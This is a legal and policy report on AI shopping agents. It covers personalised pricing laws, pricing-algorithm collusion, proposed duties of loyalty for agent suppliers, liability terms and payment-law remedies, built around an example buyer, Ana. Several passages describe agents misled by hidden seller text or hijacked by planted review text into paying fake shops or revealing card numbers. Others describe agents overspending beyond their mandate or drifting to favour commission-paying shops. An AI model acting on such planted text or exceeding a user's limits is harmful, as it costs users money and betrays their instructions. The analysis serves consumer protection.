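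The FTC is also relying on disclosure. Its chairman acknowledged in August that it can't ban personalised pricing in all circumstances. *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) starts from the idea that in many markets people expect to see the same price as everyone else, so a seller that shows them a different price without saying so may be deceiving them. Under the proposal, sellers should disclose both that a price is personalised and what the personalisation is based on, according to Baker McKenzie's *FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing* (2026).

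#### Gaps that agents could widen

Most of these laws apply only if the seller uses personal data. A shop that charged every recognised agent $10 more might not be using any, because the surcharge would depend on the buyer's software and not on anything about Ana. The FTC could still call a hidden surcharge deceptive, but these pricing laws probably wouldn't apply to one that the shop stated openly.

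Sellers could also use discounts to get around these rules. The seller could set a list price of $200, then give most buyers $35 off and Ana $11 off, so most buyers would still pay $165 and Ana would still pay $189. Connecticut permits a range of discounts if the retailer prominently posts their terms, so an agent could at least find them. New Jersey is stricter about groceries and requires sellers to offer such discounts uniformly to everyone who meets public criteria.

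New York's law is harder to apply to bargaining. If Ana's agent tells a shop's pricing software that she has $200, and the software uses that figure to make an offer, the shop has used her personal data in an algorithm, which the law's wording seems to cover. But nobody would call it surveillance if Ana told a market trader the same figure and he based his next offer on it, and a court might hesitate to require a warning for every automated negotiation.

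### Does a notice to an agent do any good?

An agent that reads page code may be more likely than a hurried person to see New York's notice. What it does next depends on its design. A well-built agent could then get a second quote from another shop, or from the same shop without Ana's account, which few people would bother to do. But an agent that is only looking for headphones under $200 has no reason to react to a notice on a $189 pair, and Ana will never know the notice was there.

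The notice also leaves out the most useful fact, that other people paid $165. It doesn't state whether the data raised or lowered the price. Connecticut's notice for businesses outside its retail ban does, with the words "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA".

A number would be more useful to software than either sentence. If sellers had to include the price they would offer a stranger as a separate field in the checkout data, ordinary code could subtract it from the price Ana was offered. The agent could then tell Ana that the seller was charging her $24 more because of her data, or automatically refuse any personalised increase. The existing notice laws don't require sellers to send this price.

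New York's law covers prices shown to New York consumers, but an agent may browse from a server in another state. The shop might not learn where Ana lives until the agent enters her address, after the shop has quoted a price.

A pricing notice can help shoppers who never read it if someone else does. Geoghegan and colleagues report that New York's law required The Washington Post to disclose that it used readers' data to tailor subscription prices, and that a class action followed and is ongoing. If agents do most of the reading, journalists and regulators will have to find such notices in agents' logs or make their own test purchases.

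### Pricing agents that settle on high prices

Comparing shops only helps if one of them is cheaper. Sellers increasingly use software to set prices, and programs that track each other's prices can learn that competitors will match any price cut. Each program may then keep its price high, even if the companies never communicate. Ana's agent could check ten shops and find the headphones at $189 in all of them, even if none of the shops used her personal data.

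*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents in simulated markets settled on prices above the competitive level although nobody had told them to collude. The CMA warns in *Agentic AI and consumers* that autonomous agents could increase the risk of such collusion, especially in markets with few sellers. It holds businesses responsible for the prices their software sets.

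Competition law deals more easily with companies that share a pricing tool. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage over software that used landlords' private data to recommend rents, and the company settled without admitting fault. A California law in force since January 2026 goes further. According to Greenberg Traurig, it bars companies from using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade. The term covers algorithms that two or more companies use and that draw on competitors' data. The law also bars anyone from coercing another business into adopting the recommended price.

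Two headphone shops that each run their own pricing agent don't obviously share an algorithm. If both agents run on the same language model, a court would have to decide whether that makes the algorithm common. It would still need to find an agreement or coercion.

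## What does the company that supplies the agent owe its user?

The company that supplies an agent owes its user whatever their contract and consumer law require. No law in the United States, the EU or the UK specifically makes the supplier of a shopping agent put the user's interests ahead of its own, as a human agent generally must. This gap matters more now that suppliers are starting to earn money from the shops where their agents buy.

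### How suppliers earn money from purchases

A company that gives Ana a free shopping agent has to pay for it. It can charge sellers a commission on each sale, sell them a better position in the agent's results, or steer her to its own shop. If it charged Ana a subscription instead, it would have less reason to care where she shops.

On 21 October 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that businesses would pay a fee when Muse helped them complete a sale (Osmonbekov, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, 2026). Meta doesn't appear to have published a rate. Zuckerberg also wants income from subscriptions, according to Sunny K S in *Meta's Muse AI*.

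A percentage commission gives the supplier a reason to favour higher prices, even if every shop pays the same rate. At a 5% rate, the supplier would earn $9.45 if Ana paid $189 for headphones and $8.25 if she paid $165. It would earn $1.20 more when she spent $24 more. If only the more expensive shop paid a commission, the supplier would earn $9.45 more from a sale there than from one at the cheaper shop.

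Suppliers usually promise that payments from sellers don't affect what users see. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025, it charged sellers a fee on completed purchases and said the fee had no influence on ChatGPT's product results. But when several shops sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they offered Instant Checkout. Buying inside the chat is convenient, which is a legitimate reason to favour those shops, but they are also the shops that pay OpenAI. Users can't tell whether convenience or the fee mattered more, and OpenAI's staff might have found it hard to tell too.

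Amazon's conflict of interest comes from owning a shop. In May 2026 it merged Buy for Me into a broader agent, Alexa for Shopping, which draws on a customer's full shopping history, preferences and audio data. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, points out that Amazon has an incentive to keep customers in its app, collect data on what they buy from competitors, and favour its advertising partners. Customers aren't told how the agent weighs Amazon's products against others. The brief gives no evidence that the agent actually steers people this way.

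An agent can come to favour shops that pay its supplier commission even if nobody instructs it to. Suppose the supplier tests two versions of the agent and keeps the one that brings in more revenue. After enough rounds, the agent could lean towards shops that pay well. Neither its code nor its prompt would mention commission, so an investigator looking for an order to steer customers wouldn't find one.

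### What a human agent would owe Ana

If Ana hired a person to buy headphones for her, that person would owe her a duty of loyalty under the law of agency. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* requires the agent to act for her benefit in everything connected with the job. Unless Ana agrees, the agent can't take a benefit from the seller because of the purchase or act for the seller in the same deal. The agent also can't use Ana's confidential information for their own purposes.

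The user's agreement only counts if the agent has told her the important facts. It also has to concern a particular transaction, or a type of transaction she could reasonably expect. A vague statement in a long document that the agent "may receive compensation from partners" might not be enough.

Courts strictly enforce the ban on secret profits. In *FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital Partners* (2014), a company negotiated the purchase of a Monte Carlo hotel for a group of investors, who paid €211.5 million. The seller paid the same company a €10 million commission without the investors' informed consent. The UK Supreme Court held that the commission belonged to the investors.

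The rule applies even when the user loses nothing. A person shopping for Ana who secretly accepted $9.45 from the shop would owe it to her even if the headphones were the best and cheapest available. Ana therefore wouldn't have to prove what a loyal agent would have bought, which a user of a shopping agent would struggle to do.

### Why the duty doesn't automatically bind a supplier

American law treats software as a tool, so calling a program an agent doesn't make it one in this legal sense, and the program itself can't owe Ana anything.

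The supplier is a legal person and could owe the duty. Genasci Smith and colleagues think courts are unlikely to impose it, because an agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly. Ana doesn't control the supplier, which decided how its AI agent would search, rank and pay before she typed her request.

Agency law may still apply to the supplier. An estate agent also decides how to do the work, and the client's power to set the goal and call off the work is usually enough control for an agency relationship. A supplier that takes Ana's instruction, picks a shop and spends her money does something quite similar. Its terms probably deny any agency relationship, but courts look at what the parties did as well as the label they used. The three Stanford researchers concede that a company claiming to transact for a user has a role "analogous to traditional agency".

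A recent British decision shows how such a claim could fail. In *Hopcraft v Close Brothers* (2025), car dealers had arranged customers' loans and received commissions from the lenders. The UK Supreme Court held that the dealers owed the customers no duty of loyalty, because they were selling cars and pursuing their own interests throughout. One customer still won under a statute on unfair credit relationships. The lender had paid the dealer a commission equal to 55% of the total charge for his loan, and nobody had properly told him about it.

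A company that only supplies an agent is harder to compare to a car dealer, because it has nothing of its own to sell Ana in the headphone purchase and may have advertised the agent as acting for her. Amazon looks more like the dealer, because customers know it runs a shop. No court is known to have decided whether the supplier of an AI shopping agent owes its users a duty of loyalty.

### What suppliers must already disclose

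Consumer law requires some openness about payments, but it doesn't require loyalty to the user. The FTC's endorsement guides call for companies to disclose connections that might affect how much weight people give a recommendation. Genasci Smith and colleagues think the guides should in theory cover agents, but say it is unclear whether regulators will apply them to agents that act with little consumer involvement. They also see a possible unfairness case against suppliers whose agents favour the supplier's own products. The FTC's AI cases so far have mostly been about false marketing.

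EU law always treats it as unfair to show search results without clearly disclosing that someone paid for a higher ranking. Payment includes a higher commission in return for a better position, but not an ordinary fee that every seller pays. The rule refers to search results, and an agent that picks one pair of headphones and buys it may never show Ana any results, so it is uncertain what the supplier would have to label.

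In the UK, the closest description of a shopping agent is an example in the Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), in which a business's AI agent asks customers what they want and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The business should clearly disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks the results, and any links with the companies whose deals it recommends.

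### Proposals for a duty of loyalty

#### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, published a draft bill in June 2026 that would make suppliers of AI agents act like fiduciaries, who must legally put someone else's interests first. The bill is called the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*.

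Suppliers would register with the FTC, which would keep a public list of trusted suppliers that meet basic privacy and security standards. Agents could not act in ways that benefit their supplier "to the detriment of the user". The National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop credentials that expire, can be revoked, and show who runs an agent and what its user has allowed.

The words "to the detriment of the user" could make this duty weaker than a human agent's. Ana might have to show that the commission left her worse off, and to show that, she would need to know what else the agent could have bought. Genasci Smith and colleagues also point out that registered suppliers would not have to adopt NIST's standard once it exists, and they suggest making adoption a condition of registration. When they wrote in August, the bill was still a discussion draft with uncertain prospects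 in the Senate.

#### Stanford HAI's four duties

Genasci Smith and colleagues would place the duty of loyalty on the company that developed the model as well as the one that offers the agent. It would have four parts:

- They would have to disclose referral fees, revenue sharing and similar arrangements that could influence the agent.
- They could not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests. An example is booking a hotel that pays the supplier without mentioning a cheaper one with better reviews.
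- They could use the data from a task only to carry out that task, unless the user gave informed consent to something else.
- They would need the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial ones.

The ban on steering requires more than disclosure, because telling Ana about a commission would not excuse a bad choice. The data rule would affect pricing, because a supplier that learned from a hundred purchases how much Ana tends to pay could not sell that knowledge to shops without her consent.

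But the proposal might not cover her headphone purchase. The three researchers describe their plan as narrow and want Congress to start with sectors that are already regulated, such as healthcare and finance. Starting where a disloyal agent can do the most damage makes sense. However, sellers are about to start paying commissions on shopping on a large scale, and a few dollars per order adds up across millions of users.

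They doubt that private lawsuits would enforce the duty, even if Congress allowed them. Users won't notice most breaches, and each user would lose too little to justify a claim. So they also want suppliers to report serious incidents to the FTC, including financial losses and major departures from a user's instructions. Such reports would expose an agent that spends wildly, but a supplier is less likely to report favouritism that it profits from.

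#### The Open Markets Institute

Sally Hubbard of the Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies, says policymakers can require AI agents to work for their users, or at least make sure users know when an agent works for a corporation. She would apply traditional fiduciary duties to AI agents that do a human agent's job, and require audits. The institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* summarises her report.

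Hubbard also wants more competition. She argues that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are building agents into products that already dominate their markets, so a user who distrusts an agent may have few alternatives. She points out that business customers get better data protection from AI companies than ordinary users do, and she would use those protections as a model for everyone.

Audits deal with the problem of proof better than the other proposals. An auditor could run tests that Ana can't run herself, using the agent repeatedly and changing only which shop pays a commission. These tests could expose the bias, just as repeated runs could expose the effect of hidden text on a shop's page.

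#### Europe's route through contract law

The European Law Institute's model rules on digital assistants base the supplier's duties to the user on consumer contract law, not on the Anglo-American idea of a fiduciary.

EU law already offers something similar. Under the Digital Content Directive of 2019, a digital service must be fit for its usual purpose and have the qualities that consumers can reasonably expect, taking the supplier's public statements into account. The directive also generally covers services that people get in exchange for personal data. If a supplier advertises that its agent finds the best deal, but the agent favors shops that pay and doesn't disclose this, Ana could argue that the service is defective.

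Her remedies would be modest. She could ask the supplier to fix the agent, reduce its price or end the contract, but a price reduction is worth nothing if the service is free. The directive leaves compensation for the $24 to national law.

### Objections to a duty of loyalty

One objection is that suppliers who can't earn commissions will charge users, and people who can't afford $20 a month will get a worse agent or none. Registration and audits are also easier for Meta than for a start-up, so they could leave users with fewer of the independent suppliers that Hubbard hopes for.

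This is a good argument against banning commissions altogether, and none of the American proposals clearly bans them. A supplier could charge every shop the same flat amount per order, which would remove the reward for choosing a higher price. It could also keep commission data away from the part of the system that ranks products. The supplier would still have a reason to favor shops that pay over shops that don't, so someone would need to check whether its agent does this.

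Critics also find the duty vague. Ana's best interest might be the lowest price, the longest battery life, or not having to shop for headphones again for another five years. A court can't easily say which pair a loyal agent would have chosen, and a supplier could face a claim whenever a user found a better offer later.

The objection is weaker against the traditional rules than against a general duty to serve the user's "best interests". To apply a ban on secret profits, a judge only has to ask whether the shop paid the supplier and whether Ana had agreed, which takes no knowledge of headphones. Lawmakers worried about vagueness could start with rules like this one and leave poor choices to the ordinary rules on careless service.

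Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a deeper problem in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), an article about proposals to impose similar duties on social media companies. A company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders. If the business earns its money by exploiting users' attention and data, the directors can't be loyal to both groups, and a weak duty to users might mainly make the company look respectable.

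Genasci Smith and colleagues answer that healthcare and finance firms already balance duties to patients or clients against duties to shareholders, and that the duty to the patient or client sometimes prevails. That is a fair answer for a company whose clients pay it, but it is less convincing for one whose revenue comes mostly from sellers. Khan and Pozen would say that lawmakers should change the second company's business model itself.

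In *Agentic AI and consumers*, the CMA recognises the risk that an agent is not a "faithful servant", but argues that sweeping regulation of AI could hold back innovation and growth in the UK. It prefers to apply existing consumer law.

#### Would disclosure be enough?

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy and probably the one suppliers would dislike least, but Genasci Smith and colleagues think it can't solve the problem alone. It helps only people who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and who have a decent alternative. A user of a shopping agent may also never see the options the agent rejected.

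There is evidence that disclosure can even backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose that incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

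The advisers may have felt that a warning entitled them to exaggerate. Software wouldn't feel that, though its designers might. The other half of the result applies more directly to agents. If Ana's approval screen said "we earn a commission from this shop", she would still have to guess how much that had affected the choice. "We earn $9.45 from this order, and the same headphones cost $165 elsewhere" would be far more useful, but few suppliers would volunteer it.

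### Who is responsible under the suppliers' terms?

Agent suppliers' terms tend to make the seller and the user responsible for a purchase. With Buy for Me, Amazon left delivery, returns and customer service to the brand that sold the product, much as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Wallet. This is reasonable when a pair of headphones is broken, but it doesn't help a user whose agent bought something they never wanted.

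OpenAI's general terms for American users at the start of 2026 offered the service "as is" and limited the company's liability to $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. They also required arbitration for most disputes and barred class actions. Anthropic's consumer terms used the same $100 figure but counted payments over six months. OpenAI's European terms were more favorable to users, and under them the company accepted responsibility for losses caused by its own breach of the terms.

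Ana's $29 warranty is well below the cap. If she also overlooked the trial for a year, the total would be $173, which exceeds the cap for a free user but not for someone paying $20 a month. The "as is" clause hurts her more than the cap does, because it is meant to stop her from claiming that the supplier promised a competent agent.

American courts often enforce clauses that limit a supplier's liability, subject to unconscionability and some state restrictions. These clauses protect a supplier better against claims of mistakes than against claims of disloyalty. California, for instance, doesn't let a company exempt itself from responsibility for its own fraud, which might include secretly steering customers after promising not to.

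British law restricts these disclaimers much more tightly. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business that provides a service to a consumer must use reasonable care and skill. It can't exclude that duty or limit its liability to less than the price of the service. What it told the consumer about the service can also become part of the contract if she relied on it, so an advertised promise that the agent will stay within her budget could bind the supplier despite the small print.

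The user's claim is weaker if the agent is free. The Act's quality standards for digital content mostly apply only if the consumer paid, and it is uncertain whether giving a company personal data creates a contract for a service. The general fairness test would still apply to the supplier's terms. A clause making Ana responsible for everything the agent does, including purchases that break her clear instructions, seems open to challenge under that test. Whether she could then recover the money depends on how the law divides the loss from an agent's error.

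### The British regulators and Muse

Under March 2026 guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a business is responsible for what its AI agent does, just as it is for what an employee does. This holds even if another company designed the agent, so a supplier can't blame the developer of the underlying model. The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, and can also require it to compensate customers.

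The guidance was written for businesses that use agents to deal with their own customers, for example to answer queries or process refunds, whereas a shopping agent deals with other businesses' shops. The CMA's research paper from the same day is closer to Ana's situation because it describes an imaginary service that switches providers and buys things for its customers. It suggests safeguards including mandatory confirmation of high-risk actions and clear liability "if agent acts outside customer instructions", but doesn't specify who should be liable.

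On 30 October, as the launch of Muse approached, the four regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). It explains how existing rules apply to personal AI agents and how the regulators will cooperate, but it creates no new duties.

On 16 November the DRCF (2026) wrote to the Chancellor, two other secretaries of state and the minister for AI, setting out what the regulators expect of companies launching agents. The regulators want suppliers to approach them "early and openly". Some had done so, but "engagement has not been consistently early or open", according to the passage quoted in *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026). A week later the FCA, the financial regulator, added its own expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026).

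Meta talked to the CMA for several weeks before launching Muse in the UK. The CMA pressed Meta to reflect consumers' statutory rights in its terms, and says the resulting changes made the terms fairer. Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) points out that the CMA hasn't said which clauses Meta changed. "Required" in that headline is a little strong, since the CMA describes the changes as following its engagement with Meta and mentions no order. Meta also gave the data protection regulator a voluntary commitment on monitoring.

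The CMA's statement on Muse sets a useful standard for other suppliers. Their terms should match their marketing and should not surprise consumers about "where responsibility lies if something goes wrong". A company that advertises an agent that does people's shopping for them would struggle to meet this standard if its terms told users to check every order themselves.

The CMA could enforce that standard directly. By October it had opened 20 investigations under its new powers, and since April it had ordered more than £2.3 million in redress, according to Cochrane. The CMA says it is still in talks with Meta and will watch how Muse works in practice. Its account of those talks covers statutory rights and fair terms, but not the fees Meta plans to charge sellers.

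## Who pays when the agent buys the wrong thing?

The user usually pays, unless she can return the purchase. Buyers in the EU and the UK can return most online orders within 14 days, whoever made the mistake, while American buyers depend mostly on the shop's returns policy. Payment law may not help, because it limits losses from payments the user didn't authorise, and giving an agent her card may count as authorising whatever it buys.

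### Four ways a purchase can go wrong

- The agent misreads the instruction. Ana asks for headphones for running and gets a heavy studio pair with a cable.
- The agent exceeds its mandate. It spends $218 although she set a limit of $200.
- The seller deceives the agent, for example with a hidden sentence stating that the warranty is compulsory.
- An outsider hijacks the agent. Text planted in a product review sends it to a fake shop or makes it reveal her card number.

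Fake shops already reach people through chatbots. After the British shoe brand Russell & Bromley lost its website in 2026, fraudsters put up copies of it. In June, a scam-checking service found some of these copies in ChatGPT's answers to shopping questions, according to *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI. ChatGPT only recommended the sites, but a shopping agent might have paid one of them.

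Some failures are harder to classify because the agent may have stayed within its permissions but done something its user didn't expect. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) gives the examples of an agent that pays a genuine bill twice and one that interprets its user's instructions differently after the supplier updates the model.

### Undoing the sale

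#### Section 10 of UETA

Suppose Ana shops for herself, types 10 instead of 1, and the shop's software accepts the order without showing her a summary. Section 10 of UETA, the American statute on electronic transactions, lets her cancel the order if the software gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. She must tell the shop promptly once she notices the error, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. The shop can't exclude this right in its terms, but it can avoid the problem by adding a confirmation screen.

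The rule fits Ana's real situation badly. It covers an error an individual makes when dealing with "the electronic agent of another person". Ana made no typing error, and the program that went wrong was acting for her. The drafters' comment classifies a program's own mistake as a system error and generally leaves it to the law of mistake.

FPF reads section 10 more broadly, as a reason for suppliers to build in confirmation prompts so that users can't undo purchases later. That reading could work if Ana mistyped her limit as $2,000 and a court treated the agent as the supplier's program. But the seller would then lose a sale because of a flaw in another company's product. The prompts are a good idea whether or not section 10 requires them.

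Another part of section 10 may suit agents better. If buyer and seller have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors and only one of them follows it, the one who followed it can avoid an erroneous order that the procedure would have caught, even if a machine made the error. If a seller had agreed to check orders against Ana's signed mandate and skipped the check, she could argue that she isn't bound by an order for an item outside the mandate.

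#### The law of mistake

American courts rarely release a buyer from a contract because of a mistake that only she made. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the mistake must concern a basic assumption and materially affect the exchange. The seller must also have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, unless enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A buyer who knowingly acted on limited information may bear the risk of a mistake, and a seller would argue that anyone who lets software shop for her is acting on limited information.

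Under this test, Ana would probably lose a dispute over the studio headphones, because nothing about the order looked odd to the shop. She would have a much stronger case if the shop's hidden sentence had caused the mistake.

English law is at least as strict. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller meant to offer hare skins at a price per piece but mistakenly quoted it as a price per pound. The buyer couldn't enforce the deal because he must have realised the error. A shop that receives an ordinary order for one pair of headphones has no reason to suspect that an agent chose the wrong pair, so the customer couldn't escape the contract on this ground.

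German law is more generous, because a person can undo a declaration she didn't mean to make even if the other side didn't know about the mistake. She must act without delay and compensate the other side for losses from relying on the declaration. In 2005 Germany's Federal Court of Justice released a retailer from a sale after a software fault had changed a laptop's price from €2,650 to €245. When an agent picks unsuitable headphones, the mistake looks more like a buyer's bad choice than a garbled price, and German law generally doesn't let buyers undo a purchase because they chose badly.

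#### The 14-day cooling-off right

In the EU and the UK, Ana can usually avoid all these arguments by cancelling the purchase. The Consumer Rights Directive and the UK's matching regulations allow her 14 days from delivery to cancel without giving a reason, so it doesn't matter whether her agent misread her, overspent or believed a false claim. The shop must refund the price and standard delivery, though she may have to pay the return postage. If the shop never told her about the right to cancel, she gets up to 12 more months.

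Cancelling the headphones also ends a linked warranty automatically, even if another company provides it under an arrangement with the shop. Since June 2026, EU sellers have had to let buyers withdraw online, so an agent could handle the cancellation too. CMS expects returns to solve most cases where an agent's poor information led to an unwanted purchase.

The exceptions matter most for agents that do more than buy ordinary goods. They include:

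- hotel rooms, car hire, transport and leisure activities for a particular date
- custom-made goods and food that spoils quickly
- digital content, once the download has begun with the consumer's consent and her acknowledgement that she loses the right
- sealed goods that are unsuitable for return for health reasons, once the buyer has opened them

An agent that books the wrong ski weekend can therefore cost its user far more than one that buys the wrong headphones. Ana's shop might cite the health exception, but in 2019 the EU Court of Justice read it narrowly and let a buyer return a mattress after removing the protective film, because the seller could clean it. Over-ear headphones seem no harder to clean. The shop could still reduce Ana's refund if she had used the headphones more than was necessary to test them.

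For the free trial, the 14-day cooling-off period starts when the contract is made. In a 2023 case about Sofatutor, an online learning service, the EU court held that a subscriber normally gets only one such period. She gets another when the trial becomes a paid contract if the company didn't clearly tell her at the start that she would have to pay. Ana would want the court to add that the company must tell the subscriber herself, not just her agent.

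None of this helps against a fake shop, which won't refund anyone. Her best hope there is the payment.

### Does payment law treat the purchase as unauthorised?

#### Debit cards and bank accounts in the United States

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, cover debit cards and transfers from bank accounts. A customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering the loss pays at most $50 of the unauthorised charges. If she reports later, she pays at most $500, but that cap does not cover transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sent the statement showing the problem. The bank has to prove that a disputed payment was authorised.

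A transfer is unauthorised if somebody other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. But if the customer gave someone her card or login, that person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until she tells the bank that the person may no longer use it. If Ana lends her nephew her debit card to buy a pizza and he buys a games console, the bank does not have to refund her.

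The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group of American retail banks, discusses whether the same exception covers AI agents. Regulation E counts the company that supplies an agent as a "person", but not the agent itself. If Ana typed her card number into the supplier's app, she arguably gave it to that company, which would make the agent's overspending like her nephew's. If she runs the agent on her own laptop, the bank can argue that she made the payment herself, using the agent as a tool. Neither argument helps her, and keeping the headphones weakens her claim further because she benefits from the payment.

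The answer is less clear when someone hijacks the agent. Regulation E's official commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it got the card or login through fraud or robbery. That should protect Ana if planted text makes the agent reveal her card number and a thief then uses it. If the text only makes the agent buy from a fake shop, the agent she authorised has made the payment, and the bank has a better argument for refusing to refund her.

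#### Credit cards in the United States

For credit cards, the Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z cap the cardholder's loss from unauthorised use at $50. The cap doesn't apply if the user of the card had actual, implied or apparent authority, and under the official commentary the cardholder is also liable when someone they authorised exceeds that authority. The Consumer Bankers Association considers it unclear at best whether an AI agent has such authority.

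Courts have also looked at whether the cardholder gained anything. The white paper cites *Citibank v. Gifesman* (2001), in which a man received $25 a month for letting someone else use his account. A Connecticut court held that he couldn't call the disputed charges unauthorised, even if a different person had made them.

For purchases above $50, Regulation Z also lets a credit cardholder refuse to pay the bank for the same reasons she could refuse to pay the shop, as long as she has tried to settle with the shop and still owes the money. The purchase must normally have taken place in her home state or within 100 miles of her home, a rule that is hard to apply online. The right to refuse payment could help Ana if the shop tricked her agent, but not if the shop honestly delivered what the agent ordered.

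#### Europe and the UK

Under EU and UK law, liability depends on whether the payer consented. If she didn't, her bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day, and her loss is capped at €50 in the EU or £35 in the UK. The cap doesn't protect a customer who committed fraud or was grossly negligent with her login or card details. In the US, a bank can't use a customer's carelessness to raise her liability under Regulation E. A German or British user who gives an agent her banking password may therefore face an argument about gross negligence that an American wouldn't.

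Ashurst points out that a payer can consent to a payment in the form she and her bank have agreed. In the UK, she can consent in advance. Pinsent Masons gives the example of a user who lets her agent spend £100 a month. She has approved a budget but no particular purchase, so it is hard to say which payments are unauthorised.

Banks must also apply strong customer authentication to many electronic payments. The payer must supply at least two of three things: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as a phone; and something she is, such as a fingerprint. For online payments, she must also be made aware of the amount and the payee, according to Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation*. If Ana uses her fingerprint to approve a displayed total of $218, she has almost certainly authorised the payment, even if she didn't notice that it included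 a warranty.

If an agent pays while the payer is asleep, she doesn't see the amount. Some exemptions from strong authentication allow this, such as the one for small payments. If no exemption applies and the bank still doesn't require strong authentication, she bears no loss from an unauthorised payment unless she acted fraudulently. But she must first show that the payment was outside what she consented to, and missing authentication doesn't prove that.

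An older refund rule may suit overspending better. It applies in the EU and the UK to payments made through the seller, as card payments generally are. A payer can reclaim the payment if she authorised it without fixing the exact amount and it came to more than she could reasonably have expected. She has eight weeks to ask. Lawmakers had bills such as hotel and car hire charges in mind, but the rule also seems to cover a $218 charge after an instruction to spend "at most $200". A bank might answer that the exact amount was available to Ana's agent when it paid. The rule wouldn't help Ana if the headphones were unsuitable but cost what she expected.

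The UK also has a scheme to reimburse victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. It doesn't cover card payments. The scheme applies when the fraudster manipulates, deceives or persuades "a consumer", and RUSI finds it unclear whether deceiving Ana's software counts. Both schemes could therefore exclude a transfer made by a hijacked agent, the first because the payment counts as authorised and the second because the fraudster deceived software rather than a person. It would make little sense to protect Ana when a fraudster fools her directly but not when he fools the program she uses.

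### Can a chargeback help?

A chargeback is a dispute under the card network's own rules. Ana complains to her bank, which sends the claim through the network to the shop's bank. The shop can accept the loss or send evidence, such as proof of delivery. If the banks still disagree, the network decides.

The card networks offer more protection than the law requires, including zero liability for unauthorised payments. Cardholders can also dispute duplicate charges and charges for goods that never arrive, goods that don't match their description, and subscriptions that continue after cancellation. Ana can therefore dispute a payment to a fake shop, a second payment by her agent for the same purchase, or a trial that keeps charging her after she cancels.

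When an agent misreads an instruction, the dispute fits no obvious category, because the shop delivered exactly what the agent ordered. In *When AI Clicks “Pay”*, the law firm Sheppard Mullin expects more disputes of this kind, in which the customer calls a charge unauthorised while the bank and the shop consider the agent's payment valid. The firm thinks companies will do better in disputes if they can show which instruction the agent followed and why it paid.

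For British credit card holders, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 also makes the card company jointly liable with the shop for misrepresentation or breach of contract if an item cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. Ana's headphones would probably qualify on price, but the warranty alone would not. The protection also depends on a link between the card company and the shop, and the company supplying the agent can break that link if it takes Ana's money and pays the shop separately.

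All four global card networks have launched frameworks for agent payments, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. So far these frameworks mostly cover how to identify the agent and prove what the user allowed. EMVCo's draft (2026) focuses on purchases where the user's intent has to be managed over time. Pinsent Masons reports that Worldpay, a payment processor, has adjusted its fraud and chargeback practices for agents.

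Better records should help with overspending. A panel at a November banking conference discussed how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). A signed mandate would show the $200 limit, but it could also prove that Ana approved a purchase she now regrets.

The agent's choice of payment method can matter more than any of these rules. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower fees may switch to stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to a currency, or other systems without chargebacks. Banks earn fees from cards, so they have an interest in giving this warning. Still, if an agent saves Ana 2% on a $189 order by using such a system, she saves $3.78 but may lose the right to dispute the full charge.

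### Claims against the agent supplier

When the agent misread the instruction or overspent, the seller did nothing wrong, so Ana would often claim against the agent's supplier instead. Her claim in contract depends on what the supplier promised and how far its disclaimers are enforceable. In England, a bad result alone would not prove that the supplier breached its duty of reasonable care and skill.

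The buyer has the strongest claim against the agent's supplier when the agent overspends. A fixed check on the total would have prevented it, so a supplier that left it out looks careless. It is harder to prove that the agent misread a request like "headphones for running", which leaves room for judgement. If a seller or an outsider tricked the agent, a court would probably ask whether the trick was well known and what other suppliers did about it.

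Even then, she would have to prove a loss. The $29 warranty is an obvious loss if the shop won't refund it. If the agent bought studio headphones that are worth what she paid, she may have lost little more than the time and postage needed to replace them.

Negligence law adds little because American and English courts generally don't let people use it to recover purely financial losses. There are exceptions, such as when a professional took responsibility for advice. German tort law has a similar limit, so Ana would again rely on her contract.

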